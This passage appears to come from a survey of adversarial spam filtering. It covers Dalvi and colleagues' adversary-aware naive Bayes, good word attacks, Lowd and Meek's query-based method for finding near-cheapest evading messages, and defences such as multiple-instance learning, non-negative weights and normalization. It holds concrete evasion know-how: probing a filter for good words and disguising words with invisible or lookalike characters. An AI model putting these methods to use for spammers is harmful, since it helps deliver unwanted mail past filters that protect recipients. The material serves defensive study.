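| Disguise "order" | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Disguise "cheap" | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Disguise "pills" | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
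| Add "meeting" | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

No single change lowers the score enough. If each change counts as 1, the smallest total that works is 2, and the spammer can reach it in two ways. Disguising "cheap" and "pills" lowers the score by 3.5, and disguising "pills" and adding "meeting" lowers it by 3.2.

A disguise may well carry a higher penalty than an added word, because it makes the message look suspicious or harder to read. If the penalty is 2 for a disguise and 1 for an added word, disguising both words has a total penalty of 4. Disguising "pills" and adding "meeting" has the lowest total, 3, and the resulting message scores 0.8.

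Written out in general, this is an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 otherwise:

minimize Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap

Wᵢ is the cost of the change, gᵢ is how much the change lowers the score, and the gap is the distance from the message's score to the threshold. When a feature has more than two possible values, as when a word has several synonyms, each replacement has its own δ and the spammer may choose at most one.

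Choosing the changes with the highest ratio of score reduction to cost until the message gets through does not always minimize the total cost. "Order pills" scores 2.5, so it needs a reduction of 1.5. Adding "meeting" has the best ratio, followed by disguising "pills", and together they cost 3. Disguising "pills" alone would have been enough, at a cost of 2. In general, finding the lowest-cost set of changes is as hard as the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

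Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the scores to a grid and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. Suppose the program needs a reduction of 3.0 and is considering the word "attached". If the spammer adds it, at a cost of 1, the other four words have to supply the remaining 2.2. The minimum cost of doing that is 3, so the total is 4. If the spammer leaves "attached" out, the other four words have to supply the full 3.0, which also has a minimum cost of 3, so leaving it out is better. The program solves each smaller problem in the same way and stores the result. The amount of computation grows with the size of the gap on the grid multiplied by the number of possible changes, and a finer grid gives a more exact answer.

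A quick check lets the program skip some cases that have no solution. In the example, adding "meeting" gives the best ratio, 1.2 points per unit of cost. If a delivered message were worth only 2 units, the spammer would need at least 3.0/2 = 1.5 points per unit. No change reaches that ratio, so the spammer could give up at once.

### A filter that allows for the camouflage

Now suppose the filter receives a message with the features "order", "cheap" and "meeting". Naive Bayes gives it 0.8 and delivers it. The designer, however, knows what the spammer would do to each possible message, and can therefore list the original messages that would have ended up looking like this one. The adversary-aware filter adds up their probabilities:

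P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

This is the only part of naive Bayes that changes. The probability that a legitimate message looks like x′ stays the same.

The example has four possible originals if a delivered message is worth more than 3 to the spammer. Suppose 20% of unaltered spam contains "pills" and 2% contains "meeting". Naive Bayes treats the words as independent, so a spam message without "meeting" is 49 times as common as the same message with it (0.98/0.02), and a spam message with "pills" is a quarter as common as the same message without it (0.20/0.80).

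| Original spam message | What the spammer did | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|
| order, cheap, meeting | nothing | 1 |
| order, cheap | added "meeting" | 49 |
| order, cheap, pills, meeting | disguised "pills" | 0.25 |
| order, cheap, pills | did both | 12.25 |

The total is 62.5, so the message is 62.5 times as likely to have come from a spammer as naive Bayes calculated. The score is a logarithm, so multiplying the probability by 62.5 adds about 4.1 to the score. This raises it from 0.8 to 4.9, and the filter now blocks the message.

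The correction applies only to messages that would go back over the threshold if one change were undone, because a spammer who is penalized for every change makes no unnecessary ones. "Meeting attached" scores −2.0, and undoing one change would not bring it above 1.0, so it can't be anyone's minimum-cost camouflage and its score stays the same. However, the filter now blocks a legitimate message that happens to contain "order", "cheap" and "meeting".

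Other legitimate messages benefit, such as "Cheap order attached", from a colleague in purchasing, which naive Bayes blocked because it scored 1.2. A spammer with that message could have added "meeting" for one unit and got it through. If all spammers play their best move, none would have sent it unchanged, so it must be legitimate and the filter delivers it.

With a large vocabulary, there are far too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the sum and use the lower bound in their experiments. Of the altered originals, it counts only those that differ from the received message by one change. In the five-word example, this keeps two of the three altered originals. Together with the unaltered message, they contribute 50.25 of the 62.5, giving a score of 4.7. With this shortcut, the filter classified a message in under five milliseconds on average.

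### What happened on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, the linguistics mailing-list collection from Androutsopoulos and colleagues' experiments, which contained 481 spam messages. Dalvi and colleagues split the collection into ten parts for cross-validation and had a simulated spammer alter the spam in the test part.

The spammer could attack in three ways. In one, it added words at one unit each, up to 20 words, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail. In another, the price of a word depended on its length, which allowed 200 characters in all. In the third, it replaced words with synonyms from WordNet at one unit each. At the mildest penalty for false positives, 10, the two filters made these errors:

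| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes | Spam missed by aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Naive Bayes caught about 80% of the spam before the attack, but none once the spammer could add words. Because it still blocked two legitimate messages, its average payoff in the game was then 0.66 per message, slightly worse than the 0.67 for using no filter and delivering everything.

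The 20-word allowance was also generous. In a similar experiment, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, later let the spammer add at most two words, and naive Bayes again missed all the spam in Ling-Spam.

The aware filter undid the word attacks almost completely but did little more. Under attack, it missed 93 spam messages, while naive Bayes had missed 94 before any attack. The counts were 123 and 124 at a penalty of 100, and 164 and 165 at a penalty of 1,000. At each penalty, the two filters probably missed mostly the same messages, since the spammer doesn't alter messages that already get through.

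Synonyms were harder to counter. The aware filter missed 164 messages, about a third of the spam, but naive Bayes missed 408.

One blocked message exaggerates the aware filter's gains at the highest penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 for each false positive, naive Bayes blocked one legitimate message, while the aware filter blocked none in any of the three attacks. That message lowered naive Bayes's average payoff by about 0.35, on a scale where a perfect filter earns 1. A difference of one or two messages out of 2,412 is weak evidence about false positives.

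Dalvi and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. The attacks hurt naive Bayes more there because spam made up over half of the mail, and the filter's average payoff fell below zero. To test a version of ordinary drift, they also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on the second collection. The results were only marginally worse than after training on the second collection. This was a mild test, since conference and job mail is fairly similar to mail from a linguistics mailing list, but deliberate changes still did much more damage than drift.

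### Why the repeated game oscillated

A real spammer would also respond to the new filter. To simulate this, Dalvi and colleagues ran repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. In each round, the spammer used the filter's classifications to train a naive Bayes copy of it, then worked out the best attack on that copy. The designer then built an adversary-aware filter against the attack and trained a new naive Bayes model on the altered mail for use in the next round.

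The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached an equilibrium. The average payoff kept alternating between two values.

The five-word filter illustrates the reason. Suppose the spammer adds "meeting" to most messages in the first round. The next model trains on this mail, and because "meeting" is now common in spam, it no longer gives the word a strongly negative weight. The spammer switches to "attached". "Meeting" then disappears from spam, so the following model gives it a negative weight again, and the spammer goes back to using it.

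The oscillation depends partly on how Dalvi and colleagues set up the simulation. The spammer began each round from the original messages, and the designer trained each new model only on mail from the latest round, so the training data contained no examples of the earlier trick. A filter trained on several rounds together would probably have oscillated less. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether and when repeated play settles down, and later game models address that question.

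### How much depends on the assumptions

The aware filter requires an exact prediction of what the spammer would do with every message, so Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer also knows the naive Bayes model. They concede this is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of the classifier. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) adds that adversaries in security try to conceal information.

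Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the designer guesses wrong about the spammer. Their version gives the designer a range of beliefs about the spammer instead of one fixed set of values. The filter still sums over possible original messages, but it weights each one by the probability that the spammer would have turned it into the message received. In the earlier method, that weight is always 0 or 1.

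The comparison used 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. The designer was uncertain about the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter would block a message. When the spammer's estimates were far from what the designer had assumed, the filter with fixed values lost accuracy, while the one that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87%. When the designer's assumption was about right, the two filters did similarly well, unless the designer had allowed for too much uncertainty, which made the second filter worse. So the basic idea doesn't require exact knowledge of the spammer, although this was a small problem with only one kind of attack.

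The assumption that the spammer does not foresee the defence is more troublesome. The model's spammer prepares every message for ordinary naive Bayes. A spammer who knows about the aware filter could instead send "Order cheap pills" unaltered. The formula assumes, as it did for the colleague's message, that no spammer would send this text unaltered, because a camouflage is available for 3 units. It therefore gives the message zero probability of being spam, and the filter delivers it.

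A designer could close this gap by blocking whatever either filter blocks, but would then lose the reduction in false positives. The spammer could also still get through by disguising both "cheap" and "pills" and adding "meeting", which takes 5 units of change instead of 3 and gives a score of −0.7. A spammer facing naive Bayes would never change a message that much, so the aware filter finds no original that such a spammer would have altered into this message, and delivers it.

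Even spammers who know nothing of the defence may not behave as the model assumes. Some will send unaltered messages out of laziness, and others will add far more words than they need. Dalvi and colleagues list imperfect opponents and multiple adversaries as future work. Their error counts for the aware filter all come from spam that the simulated spammer had altered optimally, so they don't measure how the filter would handle a mix of these behaviours. Weights between 0 and 1 should help, because they allow a nonzero chance that a spammer sends a message unaltered.

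The model also assumes that the first training set contains only unaltered spam. Such a set is hard to collect once spammers have started to adapt, because the available spam already includes altered messages.

The game's costs are also invented. Replacing 20 words with synonyms may cost 20 units in the game, but it could easily ruin a short advertisement, as the replacements that Karlberger and colleagues got from WordNet suggest. Adding 20 harmless words at the bottom does much less damage to the sales pitch. A spammer's real costs depend on which words change and whether the reader still buys, which a fixed cost per word does not capture.

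Finally, the experiments did not include misspellings. Dalvi and colleagues mention spammers who break up words with punctuation as one reason for their work, and their equations can represent a disguise as a change from 1 to 0, as in the five-word example. But the simulated spammer could only add words or replace them with synonyms. WordNet offers few replacements for each word, so the number of possible originals stayed small. If spammers could disguise any word, the designer would have to consider that any of the thousands of words absent from a message might have been in the original.

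Because its vocabulary is fixed, the model also does not use an odd spelling such as "p1lls" as evidence. Dalvi and colleagues suggested letting people add new features between rounds of the game, which would allow a filter to use such spellings, but they did not test this idea.

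## How do added legitimate words get spam through, and what stops them?

Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer could choose the best words to add because it had access to every weight in the filter. A real spammer has to find those words some other way. The effort can be worthwhile because, as Graham (2003) pointed out in *So Far, So Good*, the only two ways past a Bayesian filter are to use more good tokens or fewer bad ones. Adding good tokens leaves the sales pitch unchanged, and the spammer can put the same block of text at the bottom of every message.

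In a good word attack, a spammer adds words common in legitimate mail to a spam message. This works because a bag-of-words filter gives a word the same weight wherever it appears. In the five-word filter, "order pills" scores 2.5, well above the threshold of 1.0. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "attached" below it, the score falls to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message, though neither word has anything to do with pills.

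### Guessing which words are good

Adding random dictionary words to spam mostly doesn't help it get past a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes a 2004 test on POPFile, the Bayesian filter he worked on. He added random words to a short spam message, and the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered copies.

Adding a word helps spam get past a filter only if the word is more common in legitimate mail than in spam, and the average dictionary word isn't. Lowd and Meek checked this on their Hotmail filters, whose vocabulary included about 23,000 words from a spell-checker's dictionary. On average, these words had slightly positive weights, which made a message look more like spam. Adding 132 of them at random would have doubled the median blocked message's distance above the naive Bayes filter's threshold, and 555 would have done the same for the maxent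 filter. Their explanation, which they credit to Graham-Cumming, is that most email was spam by then and much of it already contained random words, so a random word had become weak evidence of spam.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a more mixed result in 2004. They took a one-line advertisement for spyware removal and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions for each number. In one series the words came from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words. They tested two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, using 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages for training. CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave these verdicts:

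| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: legitimate | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 | 63 | 0 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Dictionary words got spam past SpamBayes, but the spammer needed about four times as many of them as of common words. Training the filter on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words added, the trained filter still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions.

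Wittel and Wu thought the training mail or the scoring method might explain why their result differed from Graham-Cumming's. Graham-Cumming mentions another criticism, that their test messages had very few headers, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. The SpamBayes developers were puzzled too, and one of them expected common words to have nearly neutral scores, which the filter mostly ignores. But Meyer (2004) repeated the common-word test with a similar mix of mail in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, and SpamBayes did even worse at first. It accepted 319 of 1,000 messages with 50 added words, while in Wittel and Wu's test it had accepted none. Meyer's unaltered message scored only 0.93 on a scale where theirs had scored 1.0, so the added words didn't have to lower the score as much. The weakness was probably real, but its size depended a lot on the test set-up.

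Guessing which words will help is hardest against a filter trained on one person's mail. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, discusses a test in which "Berkshire" and "Marriott" helped spam reach Graham-Cumming, perhaps because he had been to a conference there. The same words would not have helped spam reach Peters. But a spammer can learn something about a recipient from the web. Graham-Cumming replied that about 40% of the uncommon words on pages around his own email address occurred only in his legitimate mail. Peters had also seen a few spammers reply to people's posts on public mailing lists and quote the whole post, which is full of words its author uses. He doubted that this sold much, since people who open a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to be angry than to buy.

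A filter shared by many users lacks this protection, because its good words have to be good for everyone. Lowd and Meek tried two kinds of educated guess against their Hotmail filters, which were of this kind and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. One was to add the most frequent words in a body of ordinary English, such as news articles. The other was to add words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam, which is easy to check because anyone can collect spam. They then calculated how many words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through:

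| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: maxent | Words rare in spam: naive Bayes | Words rare in spam: maxent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Frequent words such as "the" also appear in spam, so adding each one helps the spammer very little. Choosing words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam works much better, because naive Bayes calculates its weights from a similar comparison.

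The best results, 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent, make the attack look somewhat easier than it is. The list from news articles was the best against naive Bayes and the worst against maxent, and the reverse was true of the Usenet list, so a spammer without feedback could not know which to use. The numbers are also estimates based on the typical weight of the words in each list, and a few exceed the number of words in the list.

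### Finding better words with test messages

A spammer with an account behind the filter can test which words help spam get through instead of guessing. Adding one word to a blocked message and resending it usually reveals nothing, because one word is rarely enough to get the message through. Lowd and Meek's method therefore starts by finding a message that is only just blocked.

With the five-word filter, the spammer starts from a legitimate message, "Meeting attached", which scores −2.0, and changes it one word at a time into a spam message, "Order cheap pills", which scores 4.0. Removing "meeting" and "attached" brings the score to 0, adding "order" brings it to 0.5, and adding "cheap" brings it to 2.0, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then tests other words by adding each one to "Order cheap". With "meeting" added, the message scores 0.8 and gets through, so "meeting" must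 be a good word. With "attached" added, it scores 1.2 and is still blocked. "Attached" is a good word too, but the test misses it because its weight is too small to get the message through. The blocked message could score too high for any single word to get it through, but Lowd and Meek found this rare with a large vocabulary.

A longer version of the search looks for the strongest good words by adding a known spam word and a candidate good word to the same message. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

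Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter. The table compares the results with the best guesses. Each word count is again the number needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Method | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

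Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand queries. Against maxent, they cut the number of added words from 149 to 20, while about 65,000 more queries remove only another 11. Since a spammer can easily add a few extra words at the bottom of a message, the shorter search seems better.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to defeat

Maxent caught more spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but a spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer added words to defeat it. The average good word was about equally strong in both filters, but the strongest ones were much stronger in maxent. Each of these closed about 11% of the gap between the median message's score and the score needed to pass as legitimate, so nine were enough. In naive Bayes, the strongest words the search found closed only about 3.4% each.

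This is probably partly because naive Bayes counts words that occur together as separate evidence, so a typical spam message gets a very high score and a single good word makes little difference. Maxent avoids this double counting, which makes it more accurate but also more dependent on its most informative words.

A spammer who only guesses rarely finds those words. Lowd and Meek found that naive Bayes was somewhat easier to defeat when the spammer couldn't query the filter, because fewer than 300 words were enough no matter which source of English the spammer compared with spam to choose them. Which filter is safer therefore depends on whether spammers can test it.

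The researchers also trained maxent with a stronger penalty on large weights. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. The researchers expected even smaller weights to make it less accurate on ordinary mail. Both filters became more vulnerable when they were allowed to block only 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%, presumably because the higher threshold meant that blocked spam needed a smaller drop in score to get through.

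### Retraining and other quick remedies

Graham-Cumming counters test messages by cutting off the spammer's feedback. In his successful attack in 2004, he sent 10,000 messages to one user, each with a remote image that signaled when the user opened the message. Another Bayesian program then learned which added words had worked. The attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. But a spammer with an account on the same webmail service can check which messages arrive, so blocking feedback works best for personal filters.

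Lowd and Meek considered having the filter misclassify some messages on purpose, so that spammers testing it would get unreliable answers. They rejected this because a spammer can send the same test several times and take the majority result, while ordinary users have to put up with the extra errors. Detecting lists of unrelated words didn't look promising either, because a spammer can instead use ordinary paragraphs from the web that contain the same words.

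Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. They split 10,000 later messages in half and padded each spam message in the first half with words from lists of 1,000 good words found by their searches, until it got through or they had added 100 words. They then added this half to the original training mail and tested the filters on the other half.

Before retraining, padding spam with the strongest words reduced the amount blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maxent. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had unpadded spam before the attack. They blocked slightly more in three of the four combinations of filter and word list, and 0.15% less in the fourth.

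That recovery is impressive, but the test strongly favoured the filters. The spammer apparently reused the same word lists after retraining instead of looking for new good words in the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek also gave the padded messages extra weight in training by duplicating them, and chose the number of copies that gave the best results on test mail. The published figures cover only blocked spam, so they don't show whether the retrained filters blocked more legitimate mail containing the same words. Spammers can exploit that side effect to poison a filter. Lowd and Meek called the study preliminary and said they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

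Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that once half of the training spam contained 30 added good words per message, adding such words to new spam made the filters more likely to catch it. They noted that this works only if the new messages contain the same good words as the training messages.

### Finding a nearly cheapest message without the weights

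A list of good words helps with many messages. Lowd and Meek's other 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, studies a spammer who wants to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. This is the same problem as minimum-cost camouflage in Dalvi and colleagues' game, except that the spammer doesn't know the weights and can learn about the filter only from queries.

The spammer has an ideal message x*, the version that would sell best, and pays for every departure from it:

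a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the altered message and 0 if it isn't, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that word. A product's name might have a high cost because the spammer needs it in the advertisement. In the simplest case every aᵢ is 1, so the total cost is the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

The spammer also starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The spammer then tries to find an accepted message whose cost is at most k times the lowest possible, using a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the problem's size, which includes the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the weights. Trying every combination of words would take too many queries, because each extra word in the vocabulary doubles the number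 of combinations. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter "ACRE k-learnable" if some method always finds such a message within the query limit. ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, which is slightly misleading because the spammer doesn't have to work out the whole filter.

Working out the whole filter can be extremely hard when each word is either present or absent. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5 and all the others have whole-number weights. That word can change the verdict only if the weights of the other words in the message add up exactly to the threshold. Finding out whether any combination of words does so is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. So a spammer may be unable to tell whether a given word can change the verdict.

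Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that, if every change costs 1, a spammer can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. The method starts with the accepted message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the ideal one. It then repeats two steps for as long as either of them works:

- Undo one of the changes, if the filter still accepts the message.
- Replace two of the changes with a single different one, if the filter still accepts the message.

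In the five-word filter, the ideal message is "Order cheap pills", and the accepted message, "Meeting attached", is five changes away. Restoring "order" gives a score of −1.5, and restoring "cheap" as well gives 0, so both can stay. Restoring "pills" would raise the score to 2.0, which the filter rejects, so "pills" has to remain disguised. Removing "meeting" would give 1.2, which is also rejected, but removing "attached" gives 0.8, which is accepted. Two changes are left, disguising "pills" and adding "meeting". The spammer tries replacing both with each of the three other possible changes, and none works. The spammer has used eight queries, and no knowledge of the filter's weights, to find an accepted message with as few changes as possible.

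The method doesn't always find the minimum number of changes, but it never stops at more than twice that number. Suppose it did. Compare its message with a minimal message, one that gets through with the fewest changes, and leave out any changes the two share. The minimal message has m other changes, which together lower the score by the required amount G, so at least one of them lowers it by G/m or more. The method's message has more than 2m other changes. Group any 2m of them into m pairs. If every pair lowered the score by at least G/m, the pairs alone would be enough, and the method would not have stopped, because the spammer could still undo one of the leftover changes. So some pair must lower the score by less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the best change from the minimal message would save one change and still get the message through, which contradicts the assumption that the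 method had finished.

The proof assumes that every change is equally bad for the spammer. If disguising a word is worse than adding one, replacing two changes with one may not leave the spammer better off.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on the same Hotmail filters as before, running it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The spammer could change only words on the list, which contained either the 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words from the filter's vocabulary.

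| Word list and filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maxent | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maxent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
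| Random words, maxent | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was within 17% of the minimum in every case, and the worst result in any run was 50% above it, while the theory allows 100%. Maxent was again easier to defeat. These figures exclude the runs that never got started, 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maxent. In these runs, swapping words in the body never changed the verdict, probably because other features, such as those from the headers, outweighed those words. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting with a different pair of messages.

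The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. A polynomial number can still be very large, and 261,000 test emails to improve one message is more than the 100,000 the researchers considered reasonable for a mailing of 10 million. A shorter word list cuts the median to between 9,000 and 25,000, but requires a few more changes to the message. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse and said that knowledge of email could make it much more efficient. They also left open whether what a spammer learned would still be useful after the filter was retrained.

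*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the approach beyond linear filters to classifiers for which either the accepted or the blocked messages form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of such a set can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find an accepted message with nearly the smallest possible change from the original spam need not. Keeping the exact boundary secret therefore protects a filter less than it may appear to.

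### Judging parts of a message separately

Added legitimate words get spam through because the filter combines the scores of all the words in a message into one total, where legitimate words can offset spam words. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing each message into parts and classifying the message as spam if any part looked like spam. This is multiple-instance learning, which researchers first developed to predict whether a drug molecule would bind to a protein. A molecule can take several shapes, and it counts as active if any of them binds.

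Their filter uses a version of logistic regression that estimates, for each part, the probability that it is legitimate, and multiplies the results:

P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

If one part of a message has a 95% chance of being spam, the whole message has at least a 95% chance, however legitimate the other parts look.

The hard part is dividing the message so that the spam words are separated from the added ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest cuts the message in half, assuming that spammers usually put the added words at the beginning or the end. Another ignores word order and sorts the words into three groups, typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and in between. The other two compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, either by projecting it onto each average or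 by subtracting each average from it.

They used 36,674 messages from a public collection released by the TREC text-retrieval conference in 2006. They sorted the mail by date into 11 sets, trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test sets. The table gives recall, the share of spam that a filter catches, with each filter's threshold set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

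| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Multiple-instance, subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Multiple-instance, projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Multiple-instance, halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Multiple-instance, sorted words | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so a recall of 0.500 means naive Bayes missed practically all of the padded messages. Sorting the words was the only method that worked well, though its recall on unaltered mail was about two percentage points lower than that of ordinary logistic regression. Cutting messages in half worked against short additions, but a long enough block of good words ends up in both halves. When Jorgensen and colleagues spread the good words throughout the message instead,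 recall fell further, from 0.673 to 0.506.

Only about 10% of the 500 added words were among the 500 features the filters used, so the attack was weaker than the word count suggests. In a harsher test, the spammer knew the training mail and the features, and added every known good word to all the spam. Recall fell to 0.743 for the filter that sorted words and to below 0.06 for the three ordinary filters. Only 77% of the messages the sorting filter blocked were spam, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

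They also tested a filter based on data compression. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and assigns a message to whichever model compresses it better. By default it read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the good words were at the end, so it seemed fairly resistant to them at first. When it read 10,000 bytes, recall fell to 0.627.

A simpler defense is to ignore good words, the words typical of legitimate mail. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this by training logistic regression only on words typical of spam. Added good words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72.3% of the spam, even without an attack, because it had discarded useful evidence about which messages were legitimate.

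### Making sure an added word cannot help

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes a less wasteful defense, which keeps all the words during training but sets any negative weight to zero after each training step. An added word can then raise the spam score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Legitimate mail still influences the result, because the program uses it to choose the threshold and the remaining weights.

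In the five-word filter, "meeting" and "attached" would have weights of zero. "Order cheap pills" would score 4.0 no matter how many good words the spammer added. But a colleague's message, "Cheap order meeting", would score 2.0 instead of 0.8, so the filter would now block it unless training also changed the threshold or the other weights.

Fleshman and colleagues tested logistic regression on the TREC collections from 2006 and 2007, with the 10,000 most common words as features. They assumed a spammer who knew all the weights. Seven added words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter trained on the 2006 mail, and four were enough for 2007. With non-negative weights, no added words worked. These are the results without an attack:

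| Collection and filter | Accuracy | Share of blocked mail that was spam | Share of spam blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% |

The loss in 2006 is severe. Fleshman and colleagues argue that security products should accept more misses to avoid false alarms, and that their method loses accuracy mainly through extra misses. This was true of the malware detectors they also tested, but less so of the spam filters. About two thirds of the mail in each collection was spam. If the test mail had the same mix, the non-negative filters blocked roughly 15% of legitimate messages in 2006 and 7% in 2007. Raising the threshold would reduce those errors but let through more spam.

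Fleshman and colleagues compare their 2006 result favourably with that of the multiple-instance filter, which did worse when the spammer had full knowledge. When the spammer guessed which words to add, the filter that sorted words did better, still catching 92.7% of the spam at a similar level of precision. The two studies used different vocabularies and different amounts of training mail, so neither comparison is exact. Fleshman and colleagues also suggest running an ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the non-negative one during an attack, but they don't test this on spam.

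The guarantee holds only if adding a word leaves the other features unchanged, as it does when each feature records only whether a word occurs. If a filter instead divides each word's count by the length of the message, added words reduce the values for the spam words and lower the score, even though no weight is negative. Similarly, a few altered files got through in the malware tests because the added material replaced end-of-input filler that the detector had learned to treat as slightly suspicious.

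Neither defence handles disguised words. Jorgensen and colleagues left disguises out of their study and suggested that another program could undo them before the filter ran. When a spammer writes "p1lls", the filter that sorts words can't put "pills" in the group typical of spam, because the word no longer appears in the message. In the filter with non-negative weights, the feature for "pills" changes from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 2.0 points. Disguising both "cheap" and "pills" lowers the score of "Order cheap pills" to 0.5, as in the original five-word filter. If the spammer disguises every word with a positive weight, the score is zero and the non-negative filter always delivers the message.

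Fleshman and colleagues accept this and argue that it is still worth forcing spammers to remove or alter words, because that is harder than adding them. The argument is stronger for malware, where changing existing code can stop the program from working. In an email, a spammer can insert an invisible character in the middle of "pills" with almost no effort, and the reader still sees the same word.

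## Can a filter recover the word behind the disguise?

Sharma and Lewis point out in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* that a word can be disguised in endless ways, so a filter that learns each disguise as a new word will always meet some it hasn't learned. The alternative is to work out that "p1lls", "p!lls" and other variants stand for "pills" and give the filter that word. In the five-word filter, restoring both disguised words in "Order ch3ap p1lls" would raise the score from 0.5 to 4.0.

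### Cleaning up the characters

The simplest method, normalization, applies fixed rules before the tokenizer runs. The program decodes Base64 and HTML's numeric codes, strips the markup, deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike characters with standard letters. If the spammer has put a zero-width space inside "pills" or swapped in a Cyrillic letter, the tokenizer gets the ordinary word. Deleting punctuation between single letters also turns "p-i-l-l-s" back into "pills".

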